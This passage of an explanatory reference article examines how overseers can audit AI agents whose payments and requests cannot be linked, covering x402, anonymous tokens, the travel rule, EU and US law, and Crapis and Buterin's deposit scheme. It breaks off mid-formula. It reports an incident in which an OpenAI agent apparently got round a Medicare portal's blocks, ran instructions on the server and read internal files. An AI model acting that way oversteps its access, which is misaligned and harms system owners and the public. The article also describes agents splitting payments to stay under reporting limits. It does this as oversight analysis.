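# Auditing what AI agents do overall when their individual transactions cannot be linked

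## What unlinkable transactions hide from an overseer of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as payments or web requests, on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. An overseer is anyone with a duty or an interest in checking agents: the companies that provide the AI, the websites that agents visit, auditors and public authorities. A transaction is one payment, one request or one use of a credential.

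Some of what overseers look for shows up in a single transaction, such as a payment to a known fraudster, but much of it shows up only across many. One payment of $450 to a software supplier is unremarkable. A thousand of them in a week from one operator may be significant, but an overseer can notice the pattern only if something in the records links the payments. Some systems deliberately leave out that information to protect users, which makes transactions unlinkable, meaning that an observer cannot tell whether they came from the same party. For example, Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a scheme that would stop companies that sell AI by the request from building a profile of each customer.

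The conflict between auditability and privacy predates AI agents by decades. Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, observed that the design of electronic payments could affect both personal privacy and the criminal use of payments, and wanted a system that addressed both. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which examines trust between AI agents and blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls), says that no standard yet addresses this conflict.

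### How agents pay and identify themselves

The most familiar method is an account. The operator registers with a service using an email address and a card number, and every request the agent makes arrives under that login. Card networks have also adapted their systems for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute for the card number that works only within limits the cardholder has set. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, that the network still authorises each purchase separately, which makes the method clumsy for an agent making many tiny purchases. Visa also has a wallet for agents, Visa CLI, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports the launch of a new version in November.

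The most widely used method for tiny purchases is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent requests data, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, a digital coin that tracks the value of a currency, and repeats the request. The stablecoin is nearly always USDC, which tracks the dollar. A go-between called the facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the server sends the data. A developer puts an allowance into the agent's wallet, and the agent spends it as it works, without anyone approving individual purchases.

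*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The total rose from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

But that count includes every payment through the protocol, whether or not an AI made it. x402 does not require an agent, and an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same record as one. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) took x402 payments on three blockchains, removed self-payments and other flows that did not look like commerce, and estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million. The range is wide because Hodge had to infer agency from indirect evidence, such as whether a payer's amounts varied.

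Agents also have to get past websites' defences against bots, whether or not they are paying for anything. An agent can log in to an account, or it can use Web Bot Auth, which proves which AI platform operates it but not which user it is acting for. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that this may not be enough for a website, because the agents of many users arrive from a small range of network addresses and run the same software, so a site that blocks one attacker may block every honest user of the platform as well. Cloudflare, which handles security for many websites, does not want to extend Web Bot Auth to individual users because of the risk to their privacy. It favours tokens that prove an entitlement, such as a hundred requests an hour, without identifying the holder.

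### Unlinkable to whom?

Whether transactions are unlinkable depends on who is observing them. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, requires that someone without the master key should be unable to tell whether two transactions came from the same vault or principal, though whoever holds the key can tell. Even without the key, anyone can link two payments if the agent uses the same address for both. If it uses a fresh address each time, the timing, amounts and counterparties may still allow a statistical match.

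Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, split the question up by role. Privacy Pass is a family of internet protocols for anonymous tokens. An attester vouches for a user, an issuer signs tokens for that user, and a website accepts them. (Cloudflare would give the attester's job to the AI platform: the user logs in there, and the platform controls how many tokens the user can collect.) Each party then has its own kind of blindness:

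- The website cannot tell whether two visits came from one client or from two.
- The issuer cannot tell whether two requests for tokens came from one client or from two.
- The attester cannot tell whether two of its attestations were for the same website.
- The website cannot match a visit to the occasion on which the client got the token, even if the issuer and the attester help.

These properties depend on how the system is deployed. Davidson and colleagues assume that colluding parties share everything they know. A client can also lose the protection by revealing its network address to a website, even if the cryptography has no flaws.

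So in the ideal case the AI platform can identify the user but not the website, which sees the visit without learning who made it. But an AI company that hosts the agent processes both the user's instructions and the pages the agent reads on its own machines, so tokens that hide a user from a website may hide very little from that company.

The public can see the wallets, amount and time of an ordinary x402 payment. The seller and the facilitator see more. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) reports that each payment request carries the resource's web address, a description and a stated reason, all in plain text, and that the protocol does not require either party to delete them. If a design hid the payment on the ledger and changed nothing else, the seller and the facilitator would still receive all three.

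The operator can link everything its own agents do if it keeps a log. Stantchev's software logs every payment decision and ties each entry cryptographically to the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. But an overseer who uses this log depends on the operator to run the software and hand over the result.

### The cryptography in small examples

Five ideas recur in nearly every design for unlinkable transactions.

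A blind signature is a signature on something the signer has not seen. The usual analogy is an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip inside, the bank stamps the outside, and the carbon copies the stamp onto the slip, which the customer later takes out and spends. In a digital version with small numbers, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the signer's secret exponent is 7, and the public exponent is 3. A user who wants a signature on the number 5 picks a random blinding number, 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The signer raises 7 to the secret exponent and returns the remainder, 28. The user divides by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The signer sees only 7 and 28, never 5 or 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

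A nullifier is a one-time number that exposes double use of a coin or token without revealing its owner. In the toy example, it is the 5. The user shows a website the pair (5, 14). The website checks the signature, adds 5 to its list of used numbers, and refuses 5 if it appears again. Scientific American described the same check for electronic cash, where the shop passes the customer's note to the bank, and the bank checks it against a list of spent notes before crediting the shop.

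A commitment fixes a value without disclosing it, like a sealed bid. The common method uses a hash, a function that turns any input into a short string and that nobody can feasibly reverse. An operator might publish a hash of "weekly limit $10,000" combined with a long random number. Without the random number, a reader could hash every plausible limit until one matched. Months later, the operator reveals the limit and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the operator did not change the limit. In Crapis and Buterin's scheme, users register with a hash of their secret key.

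A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise alike, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If she were bluffing, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. An operator can similarly use cryptography to prove that a set of hidden payments adds up to less than some limit. The overseer learns only that fact and needs a separate proof for any other.

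Hansen and Tschofenig (2011), in *Privacy Terminology*, define anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set. The size of this set measures how well an operator is hidden. If 200 operators collect tokens from the same issuer, and a website can learn nothing from a token except that the issuer signed it, the set has 200 members. If the website can also see that the request came from Norway, and three of the 200 are in Norway, the set shrinks to three. An operator who is the only user of a system has no anonymity, even if the system is perfectly designed.

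### A thousand payments of $450

Later sections test every design against the following case. An operator runs 50 instances, or copies, of an agent at once. In one week each instance makes 20 payments of $450 to the same supplier, for a total of 1,000 payments and $450,000. A hypothetical rule requires a report whenever one operator's payments in a week total more than $10,000.

What an overseer can find depends on what links the records.

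| What links the records | What the overseer can add up | Under the $10,000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's identity | 1,000 payments, $450,000 | 45 times the limit |
| One lasting wallet per instance | 50 separate totals of $9,000 | No total above the limit |
| Nothing, but amounts and supplier are visible | 1,000 single payments of $450 | No payer has a total |
| Nothing, and amounts and supplier are hidden | At most a number of payments | Nothing to compare with the limit |

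In the second row, the records are linked, so the overseer can follow each wallet through the whole week. The overseer still cannot see the breach, because the rule applies to operators, while the records track only wallets.

In the third row, the overseer can see 1,000 payments but not who made them. An operator can make 22 payments of $450, for a total of $9,900, and stay under the limit. The records could therefore come from one operator who spent 45 times the limit or from 46 or more operators who all stayed under it, and the overseer cannot tell which from the payments alone. The supplier's books show receipts of $450,000, so a rule about sellers would have caught the total, but the supplier may not know either whether it has one customer or hundreds.

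Splitting a large activity into small parts, each of which looks harmless or falls below a reporting limit, is called structuring. Agents make structuring easy, but they can also produce the same pattern innocently, since an operator may run 50 instances because it has 50 jobs to do. Zhang and colleagues find that the controls on agents' wallets are weak against structuring because they check whether each payment is permissible, and a series of permissible payments can still exceed what anyone intended through repetition, fragmentation or timing. Some wallets can enforce a cumulative limit, but 50 instances with separate wallets could each stay within a limit of $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also describe colluding agents whose identities each comply with the rules while the group as a whole does not.

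In one respect, the example makes the overseer's task easier than it would usually be, because its payments are much larger than most x402 payments, which are under ten cents. At ten cents each, an operator would need 100,000 payments to reach the limit. Hodge remarks that agents' payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for count, so controls designed around human spending miss them on both measures.

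### Totals, patterns and responsible parties

An overseer who cannot see what agents do may be missing any of three things. A total is a sum or a count, such as $450,000 or 1,000 payments. A pattern is a regularity across transactions, such as fifty payers all sending twenty identical amounts to one supplier in the same week. The responsible party is the person or organisation that has to answer for what the agents do. Evidence from x402 suggests that seeing one of these does not guarantee seeing the others.

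*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, made over 280 days and worth $44.1 million. The ledger is public, so the totals were easy to obtain. Although "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment", the researchers could look for patterns by tracing how wallets got their money and where their payments ended up. They found that 21% of the payments were circular (a wallet that paid itself, or a closed loop of wallets) and that another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, identified mostly by a shared source of funds.

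Finding a common funder does not identify the responsible party. A company that manages wallets for its customers will often fund them all from one treasury, which looks the same on the ledger as a single operator funding its own fleet. Ling and colleagues therefore do not claim that a cluster has one controller. In the $450 example, fifty wallets with a common funder could belong to one operator, who owed a report on $450,000, or to fifty unrelated customers of a wallet company, who spent $9,000 each and owed no report.

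Identical amounts don't help much either. In older markets they were a sign of a script, but honest agents are also automated, and they pay the same amount each time they buy from a service with a fixed price. A supplier that charges $450 per licence will receive many payments of $450.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a login or signature does not necessarily identify who is responsible, because a system can verify that the right key signed a payment without establishing who is behind the key. Web Bot Auth is a mild case, since it establishes which platform an agent comes from but not which of the platform's customers sent it. An overseer can therefore identify a responsible party of a kind, the platform, and still have no total for any operator. Ling and colleagues had the reverse problem, because they could not connect their totals and patterns to a responsible party.

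### Five tests of oversight

Whether a design allows meaningful oversight depends on more than whether someone can look. The five tests below are this reference's own. They don't come from any law or published standard, and another author might reasonably choose different ones.

- Coverage: are all the agent's transactions included? The Base ledger holds every x402 payment on Base and not one card purchase. Had the 50 instances paid for half their orders by card, an overseer with a perfect view of the ledger would have found $225,000.
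- Aggregation: can an overseer add the transactions up by agent or by operator? In the example the two answers are $9,000 and $450,000, and only the second triggers the rule.
- Open questions: can an overseer ask something new later? Ling and colleagues wanted to know how much x402 money went round in circles. Nobody had designed the protocol with that in mind, but the transfers were still on the ledger. A proof that last March's total was under $10,000 is no use to someone who now wants to know which supplier got the money.
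- Independence: does the check work without the audited party's goodwill? Ling and colleagues needed no operator's permission. An operator's private log does need it, and so does a viewing key (a key that lets its holder read an account's hidden transactions but not spend from it) if only the user can hand it over.
- Restraint: does anything limit and check the overseer? On a public ledger nothing does. Anyone can read it, for any purpose, and *Toward Web 4.0* lists what an agent's activity there gives away about its owner: intentions, holdings, trading strategy. An overseer who can add up an operator's payments to enforce the $10,000 rule can also work out every other supplier that the operator uses, and may have no business knowing.

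## The case for recording agents' transactions under a lasting identity

The most direct way to find the $450,000 in the example is to attach the operator's name, or another lasting identifier, to every payment. AI governance researchers have argued for records that carry such an identifier, mostly to learn what agents are doing. Financial regulators have argued for them too, to learn whose money is moving.

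### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the governance case in some detail in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and assess three ways of getting it.

An agent identifier lets the other party to an interaction know that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In an example from Chan's summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, an AI provider could send a bank an ID unique to the agent making a transaction, perhaps with a note of the security standards the agent meets. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as it takes them, for example by holding any payment above a certain amount until the user has looked at it. An activity log stores some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later study.

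A limit of $1,000 per payment would let all the $450 payments through. Chan accepts that monitoring works best when behaviour clearly breaks a rule, and adds that watching one system at a time may not be enough when agents act in groups. Logs can reveal some of what monitoring misses.

Logs can also reveal slow harms that have nothing to do with payments. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long run. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the decisions and later assesses the people it hired. If it is biased, each rejection may still look normal, and the worst effects may become apparent only when someone compares the use of such agents across many companies. It's hard to write a rule against this in advance, so an overseer needs old records from many agents that can be sorted by agent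 and by employer.

Sub-agents make the sorting harder. An agent can start copies of itself or hand parts of a job to other agents, so stopping it may require stopping them too. Chan and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell when one agent has created another. An overseer who finds one misbehaving instance among the 50 would want to find the other 49, and a common identifier is the obvious way to do that.

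Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect. Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can build an agent to automatically record its own activity in detail. A human purchasing manager who places a thousand orders leaves a thousand invoices but little record of the reasons for them. Kolt adds that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, so somebody still has to make sense of the records.

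All of this is easiest when an AI provider hosts the agent, since the provider can see all its inputs and outputs. An operator who runs an agent on private hardware has to do the logging alone, and someone who intends harm won't do it. Chan suggests that the services agents need could apply pressure instead. A bank, for example, might refuse to deal with an agent that lacks a digital signature identifying it. But Chan also warns that if valuable services admit only agents from approved companies, users may have to accept agents that serve them badly. Chan and colleagues don't call for any of the three measures to be put in place immediately, and ask for more work on how to limit the damage they might do.

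### From an instruction to a payment

A list of payments, even with names attached, omits much of what an audit needs. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that once an agent can move money, a market needs a way to establish who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived, and to reconstruct the transaction later. Legal responsibility stays with a person or an institution. But the agent may rely on an AI model, a data supplier, a wallet company and other agents, so an audit has to check whether every step that mattered stayed within what the responsible party had allowed.

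Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to reconstruct that chain. They object that ordinary logs record events such as "payment executed" but omit the intention and approval behind them, and they propose four kinds of record to supply this information.

Suppose a manager tells a purchasing agent to renew the company's software licences. An interaction record contains that instruction and any later approvals. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, a delegation record sets out what the sub-agent may do and until when. An authorisation transition record covers each change in the agent's permissions, such as a higher spending limit. An action record describes the payment at the point where it took effect.

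These records come from different parties, so each carries a shared trace identifier for the whole job and a pointer to the event that led to the recorded one. In one of the draft's samples, "agent-42" creates a calendar event on behalf of "user-123", and the record includes the agent's permission and when it expired. An auditor can trace the event back to the request.

The trace identifier would not be enough to find the $450,000. If the operator started each of the 50 instances as a separate job, the records would contain 50 traces of $9,000 each. Finding the total requires the field recording whom the agent acted for to have the same value in all 50 traces. Without a lasting identity for the operator, even this very detailed audit trail would show the same separate $9,000 totals as one lasting wallet per instance.

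The design does better on independence. Kuehlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should trust the agent. An agent's record of itself may be useful, but it proves nothing to an outsider, so the services the agent uses write their own records of the requests they received. A separate auditing service signs these records and enters them in a log that allows additions but no deletions. The log's receipt is evidence against anyone who later denies that a record existed. A record can also include technical evidence of what software was running when the agent acted.

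Kuehlewind and Birkholz list some problems that their architecture doesn't solve. A service may refuse to record what happened, all the parties may collude, and even a perfect record of an agent's actions doesn't make the underlying model behave better. The proposal is also still an early internet-draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards. This version was due to expire on 19 November 2026, and the specifications needed to make the architecture work have been listed but not yet written.

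### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows what investigators can do with an agent's logs, and how they manage without them. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was using it internally for training and evaluation, and the breach involved no payments. But the investigators asked which agent was responsible, what instructions it was acting on, and what else it had done, and an auditor of payments would ask the same questions.

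Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent had the dull task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, got in, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

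OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. This is a good argument for keeping logs. Because OpenAI had stored the runs, it could connect the task, the failed attempt elsewhere and the breach, and could search for behaviour it may not have known to look for in June.

Keeping logs did not lead to quick disclosure, though. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the email sat unread for almost a day and a half. The prime minister announced the breach on 23 September.

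By then outsiders were arguing about whether a hack had happened. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Reporters checked archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to an entry point that required no password, so the agent might simply have gone where the website directed it. The prime minister, however, had said that the agent found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests.

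OpenAI's email to Services Australia sounds more like the prime minister's version. In it, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the iTnews headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* says the opposite. A log of each request and reply would do much to settle these disputes, since it would show what the portal refused and what the agent tried next. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for access that was "not authorised" and for its handling of the response.

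Outsiders had to infer who was responsible. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from AI agents, including attempts to break into the same health institute. They linked those attempts to OpenAI's agents by "shared targets, tactics, and timing", the kind of inference that Ling and colleagues had to make about wallets on the Base ledger.

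The inference was reasonable, and OpenAI said that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. But Cable and colleagues date the attempts on the institute to 20 and 21 June, while the tabled documents put the agent there on the 19th. Public records can't show whether this was one agent or several. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists another case, in which a volunteer found what may be agents searching historical newspapers, and it gives the model and operator as unknown.

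If the agent had sent an identifier with every request, investigators could have looked up much of what they had to work out. But an agent that is trying to get around a website's restrictions can't be relied on to identify itself, so the AI provider would have to attach the identifier somewhere the agent could not remove it, and the portal would have to keep it.

An overseer with no right to see a company's logs has to wait for the company to disclose an incident. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave, but finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. American agencies have so far relied on voluntary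 measures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to retain evidence and notify the government when an agent gets out of control, but does not require them to do either.

### The travel rule

Financial regulators have long required banks to link transfers to an identity. Since 1996, American financial institutions have had to pass on the sender's details with any transfer of $3,000 or more, a requirement known as the travel rule. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its own version of the rule to crypto-assets.

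The rule applies to businesses, such as exchanges, that hold or transfer crypto-assets for other people. The sending firm must verify its customer's name and pass it to the receiving firm, along with the customer's wallet or account number and a further detail such as an address or national identity number. The receiving firm must identify the recipient. Both firms must keep the information for the authorities and check the names against sanctions lists. Countries may require less information and no verification for transfers worth less than 1,000 dollars or euros, unless something about them is suspicious. The European Union's version, which has applied since 30 December 2024, has no minimum for transfers between such firms.

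For agents, the customer file may matter more than the message. If all 50 instances pay from wallets at one exchange, the exchange knows that they belong to the same customer, however many addresses they use, so it can find the $450,000 itself. Ling and colleagues could not tell whether wallets with a common funder had one owner or fifty, but a wallet company that had identified its customers could tell from its own files.

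The travel rule has gaps, however. None of the payments in the example reaches the American threshold of $3,000. If the operator spreads the wallets over ten exchanges, each sees only its own share, and somebody with legal authority has to ask all ten. If the agent and the supplier both hold their own keys, no firm handles the payment and the rule doesn't apply. Gong expects agents to do much of their early dealing in decentralised finance, where software can trade on public ledgers without opening an account with anyone. In conventional finance, an agent can't become a counterparty until an institution has been through identity checks and accepted liability for it.

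### The European ban on anonymous accounts

From 10 July 2027, Article 79 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) bans credit institutions, financial institutions and crypto-asset service providers from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban covers bank and payment accounts, passbooks, safe-deposit boxes and crypto-asset accounts. It also covers any other account that allows "anonymisation or increased obfuscation of transactions", expressly including those that do so through "anonymity-enhancing coins".

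An exchange must not offer an account that hides a customer's transactions, even if it knows the customer's name. This prohibition hinders unlinkable payments much more than an ordinary identity check would. Owners of existing anonymous accounts must go through identity checks before using them again. Other paragraphs of the article restrict payments with anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU and prohibit companies from issuing bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate.

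The ban on anonymous accounts applies to firms. It doesn't make it an offence for a person to own a privacy coin, and according to the regulation's preamble it doesn't cover suppliers of wallet hardware or software who have neither access to the wallets nor control over them. An operator could therefore keep privacy coins in its own wallet and let its agents spend them, though it would have trouble buying or selling the coins on a European exchange. The article also doesn't name any coins, so it is open to argument whether the ban covers those, such as Zcash, that let users choose between public and hidden transfers.

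Exchanges began withdrawing such coins well before the deadline. OKX dropped several in January 2024, including Zcash and Monero, which hides senders, receivers and amounts by default. Binance dropped Monero the following month. Kraken stopped trading in it for customers in the European Economic Area on 31 October 2024, citing regulatory changes.

Article 79 does not account for all of this. Binance cited its own standards for listing coins. Another European law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, already prevents trading platforms from admitting coins with built-in anonymisation unless the platform can identify the holders and their transaction history. That law began to apply to exchanges at the end of December 2024, which fits Kraken's timing better. Its exception allows transactions to be hidden from others if the platform can trace them.

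### The American course

The United States started out at least as strict. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer. Mixers pool many users' coins and pay them out again so that outsiders cannot match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used Tornado Cash to launder billions of dollars. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, even for innocent purposes.

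In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority when it sanctioned Tornado Cash. The sanctions law allows the government to block property. Much of Tornado Cash consists of blockchain programs that nobody can alter, switch off or exclude others from using, and the court held that something nobody can own isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

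The court ruled narrowly, interpreting the word "property" and leaving it to Congress to change the statute. It did not find a right to use a mixer, and criminal law still applied to the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

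The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence, had meanwhile proposed two rules that would have produced many more records. The first, from December 2020, would have required banks and exchanges to identify the other party to larger transfers involving wallets that customers control themselves, and to report those above $10,000. The second, from October 2023, would have required financial institutions to report transactions they suspected of involving a mixer and a foreign element. FinCEN has withdrawn both, according to news reports of 5 October 2026.

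Neither rule had taken effect, so their withdrawal removes no existing duty. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, an exchange that serves Americans still has to register with FinCEN, identify its customers, report suspicious activity and comply with the travel rule. FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats a mixing service that accepts and pays out customers' coins as a money transmitter with the same duties, but not someone who only supplies mixing software. Unlike a European exchange, an American one may keep an account for an operator whose agents pay in privacy coins, as long as it knows whose account it is and reports suspicious activity.

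### "Data haystacks"

Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gave a speech on "data haystacks" in September 2026. The phrase refers to the complaint that governments gather records on everyone to find a few wrongdoers, and that gathering more records does not make the wrongdoers easier to find. American firms, for example, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity with FinCEN in the 2023 financial year, in addition to more than 20 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

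Peirce also objects on principle. In a speech in August 2025, Peirce argued that the government should protect people's ability to pay each other privately, as they once could with coins. In the same speech, Peirce criticised the doctrine, which American courts developed in the 1970s, that people give up constitutional protection for information they share with a bank. On this view, a person who has done nothing suspicious shouldn't have to supply a record in case the authorities want it later.

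The objection is more pressing for AI agents because their records contain much more than payments. A bank statement shows that someone paid a clinic. An agent's log might also include the symptoms the user described, the clinics the agent rejected and what the user said about the price. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that prompts and responses often contain personal or confidential information. They also acknowledge that the identifier that lets an auditor follow an agent across services exposes the user's activity on those services. Even a record whose contents are hidden reveals that something happened at a particular time. Chan warns that those who collect the information could sell it or use it for excessive surveillance.

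Identity records also leak. In May 2025 Coinbase, the company behind x402, disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer data. The theft affected 69,461 people and included home addresses and images of identity documents. Coinbase had collected the documents to comply with the kind of rules the regulators defend. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said an attack on a customer-service supplier might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

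Records held by governments leak too. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports that a Treasury employee had leaked. The public may well have benefited, since the reports showed how banks had handled dubious money. But a bank can file a report on someone who has not been charged with anything, and the people named had no way of knowing that the reports existed.

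### The regulators' reply

Regulators can point out that their rules do not put anyone's name on a public ledger. Under the travel rule, one regulated firm sends the name to another, and the authorities see it when they have grounds to ask or when a firm reports a suspicion. European law normally requires firms to delete the information five years after the customer relationship ends, and it forbids them to use anti-money-laundering data commercially. An ordinary x402 payment, by comparison, is visible to everyone forever. Someone worried about profiling might reasonably prefer a hidden ledger with named accounts to a public one without names, though Article 79 would stop a European exchange from offering the hidden one.

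They also answer the objection that investigators would have too many records to search. A lasting identity lets an investigator who suspects a particular operator pull out that operator's 1,000 payments and leave everyone else's alone. Without it, the investigator has to search everybody's payments for patterns, as Ling and colleagues did, and will probably flag many innocent people.

This is a decent argument about searching, but it doesn't address theft. Limits on who may look at a file did not protect Coinbase's customers from staff who had permission to look. Under a five-year deletion rule, records also remain exposed for a long time, particularly because the five years begin only when the customer leaves.

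AI governance researchers have suggested collecting less information. Chan proposes keeping the strictest measures for areas such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a certain tool but not what it sent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, storing a hash in the shared log and the contents elsewhere, and giving an agent a different identifier for each service it uses.

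That last measure shows how much privacy and oversight can conflict. If the operator uses one identifier per supplier, the supplier in the example still sees 1,000 payments from a single customer, and the $450,000 is easy to find. But if the operator instead buys $9,000 worth from each of 50 suppliers, every supplier sees a different name and a modest sum, and only someone who can match the 50 names to one operator can find the total.

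## The case for anonymous payment backed by deposits and penalties

If an agent uses a different identifier for each supplier, each supplier can still keep a record of the agent's requests to it. A scheme that Crapis and Buterin proposed in February 2026 is meant to prevent this too. The customer pays for each request, but the supplier cannot tell whether any two requests came from the same customer. Instead of knowing who the customer is, the supplier relies on a deposit that the customer loses by cheating.

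Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, and Crapis leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI. Their proposal is the clearest case of deliberately making automated requests unlinkable. In one example, a user deposits $10 and makes 10,000 requests, perhaps to run a bot.

### Why the seller should not know the buyer

Companies usually sell developers access to AI models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Crapis and Buterin object that an ordinary account lets the provider link every request to one identity. The requests are sensitive because people put personal matters into their prompts. Paying for each request separately on a blockchain would remove the need for an account, but it would be slow and expensive and would leave a public record. Crapis and Buterin want users to deposit money once and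 then make thousands of requests that the provider cannot combine into a lasting profile.

A pseudonym would not achieve this. In the discussion below the proposal, one participant imagines somebody who asks a model about a local restaurant and later, in a separate conversation, asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. A provider that can link the two requests knows where a dissident likes to eat, even if both were made under a pseudonym. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, argues more generally that identifying people from their data has become so easy that each query needs to be unlinked from every other. Otherwise, one careless request could reveal who made all the others.

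People who want the strongest models will probably have to keep renting them and sending their prompts to someone else's computer, although some participants thought that anyone with such worries would simply run a model at home. Buterin had tried this with a mid-sized open model on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. It ran at a comfortable speed and wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake, but it kept making mistakes on a hard piece of cryptographic code. Buterin eventually gave that job to Claude, which got it right first time.

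### A deposit, numbered tickets and refunds

To register, the user's software picks a secret key, k, and sends a deposit, D, and a hash of k to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The contract adds the hash to a public list of registered users.

Each request uses up a numbered ticket (0, 1, 2 and so on). The user keeps the number hidden from the server and sends a zero-knowledge proof that the key behind the request is on the list and that its owner can afford this ticket. The server learns that some registered user has paid, so the anonymity set is everyone on the list, at least as far as the proof is concerned.

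Pricing is awkward because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. Each ticket therefore reserves the highest possible cost of a request, C_max. Once the server knows the actual cost, it signs a refund ticket for the difference, and the user keeps it. The user may use ticket number i only if

(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

where R is the sum of all refunds so far. The left side has i + 1 because the numbering starts at zero. The zero-knowledge proof covers this sum as well, so the server can check that the user is solvent without seeing the ticket number or the user's refunds.

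Suppose a user deposits $100, each ticket reserves $1, and each call costs 20 cents. Without refunds, the user could make 100 calls. But the user gets 80 cents back after each completed call, so they can make more than 100.

| Calls completed | Total reserved if the user makes one more | Deposit plus refunds | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $100.00 | Yes |
| 100 | $101 | $180.00 | Yes |
| 495 | $496 | $496.00 | Yes |
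| 496 | $497 | $496.80 | No |

The user can make 496 calls, one after another, for a total of $99.20. The remaining 80 cents would pay for four more calls at the usual price, but it can't cover the dollar that the next ticket has to reserve. The user can also send requests at the same time, up to 100 before the first refunds arrive.

### Using a ticket twice

Since the server never sees ticket numbers, a dishonest user might try to use one ticket for two requests. An ordinary nullifier would let the server refuse the second request. Crapis and Buterin use a rate-limit nullifier, which also reveals the dishonest user's secret key.

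For each ticket, the user's software hashes the secret key and the ticket number together to get a number, a. It also hashes the request itself to get a number, x, and computes

y = k + a · x

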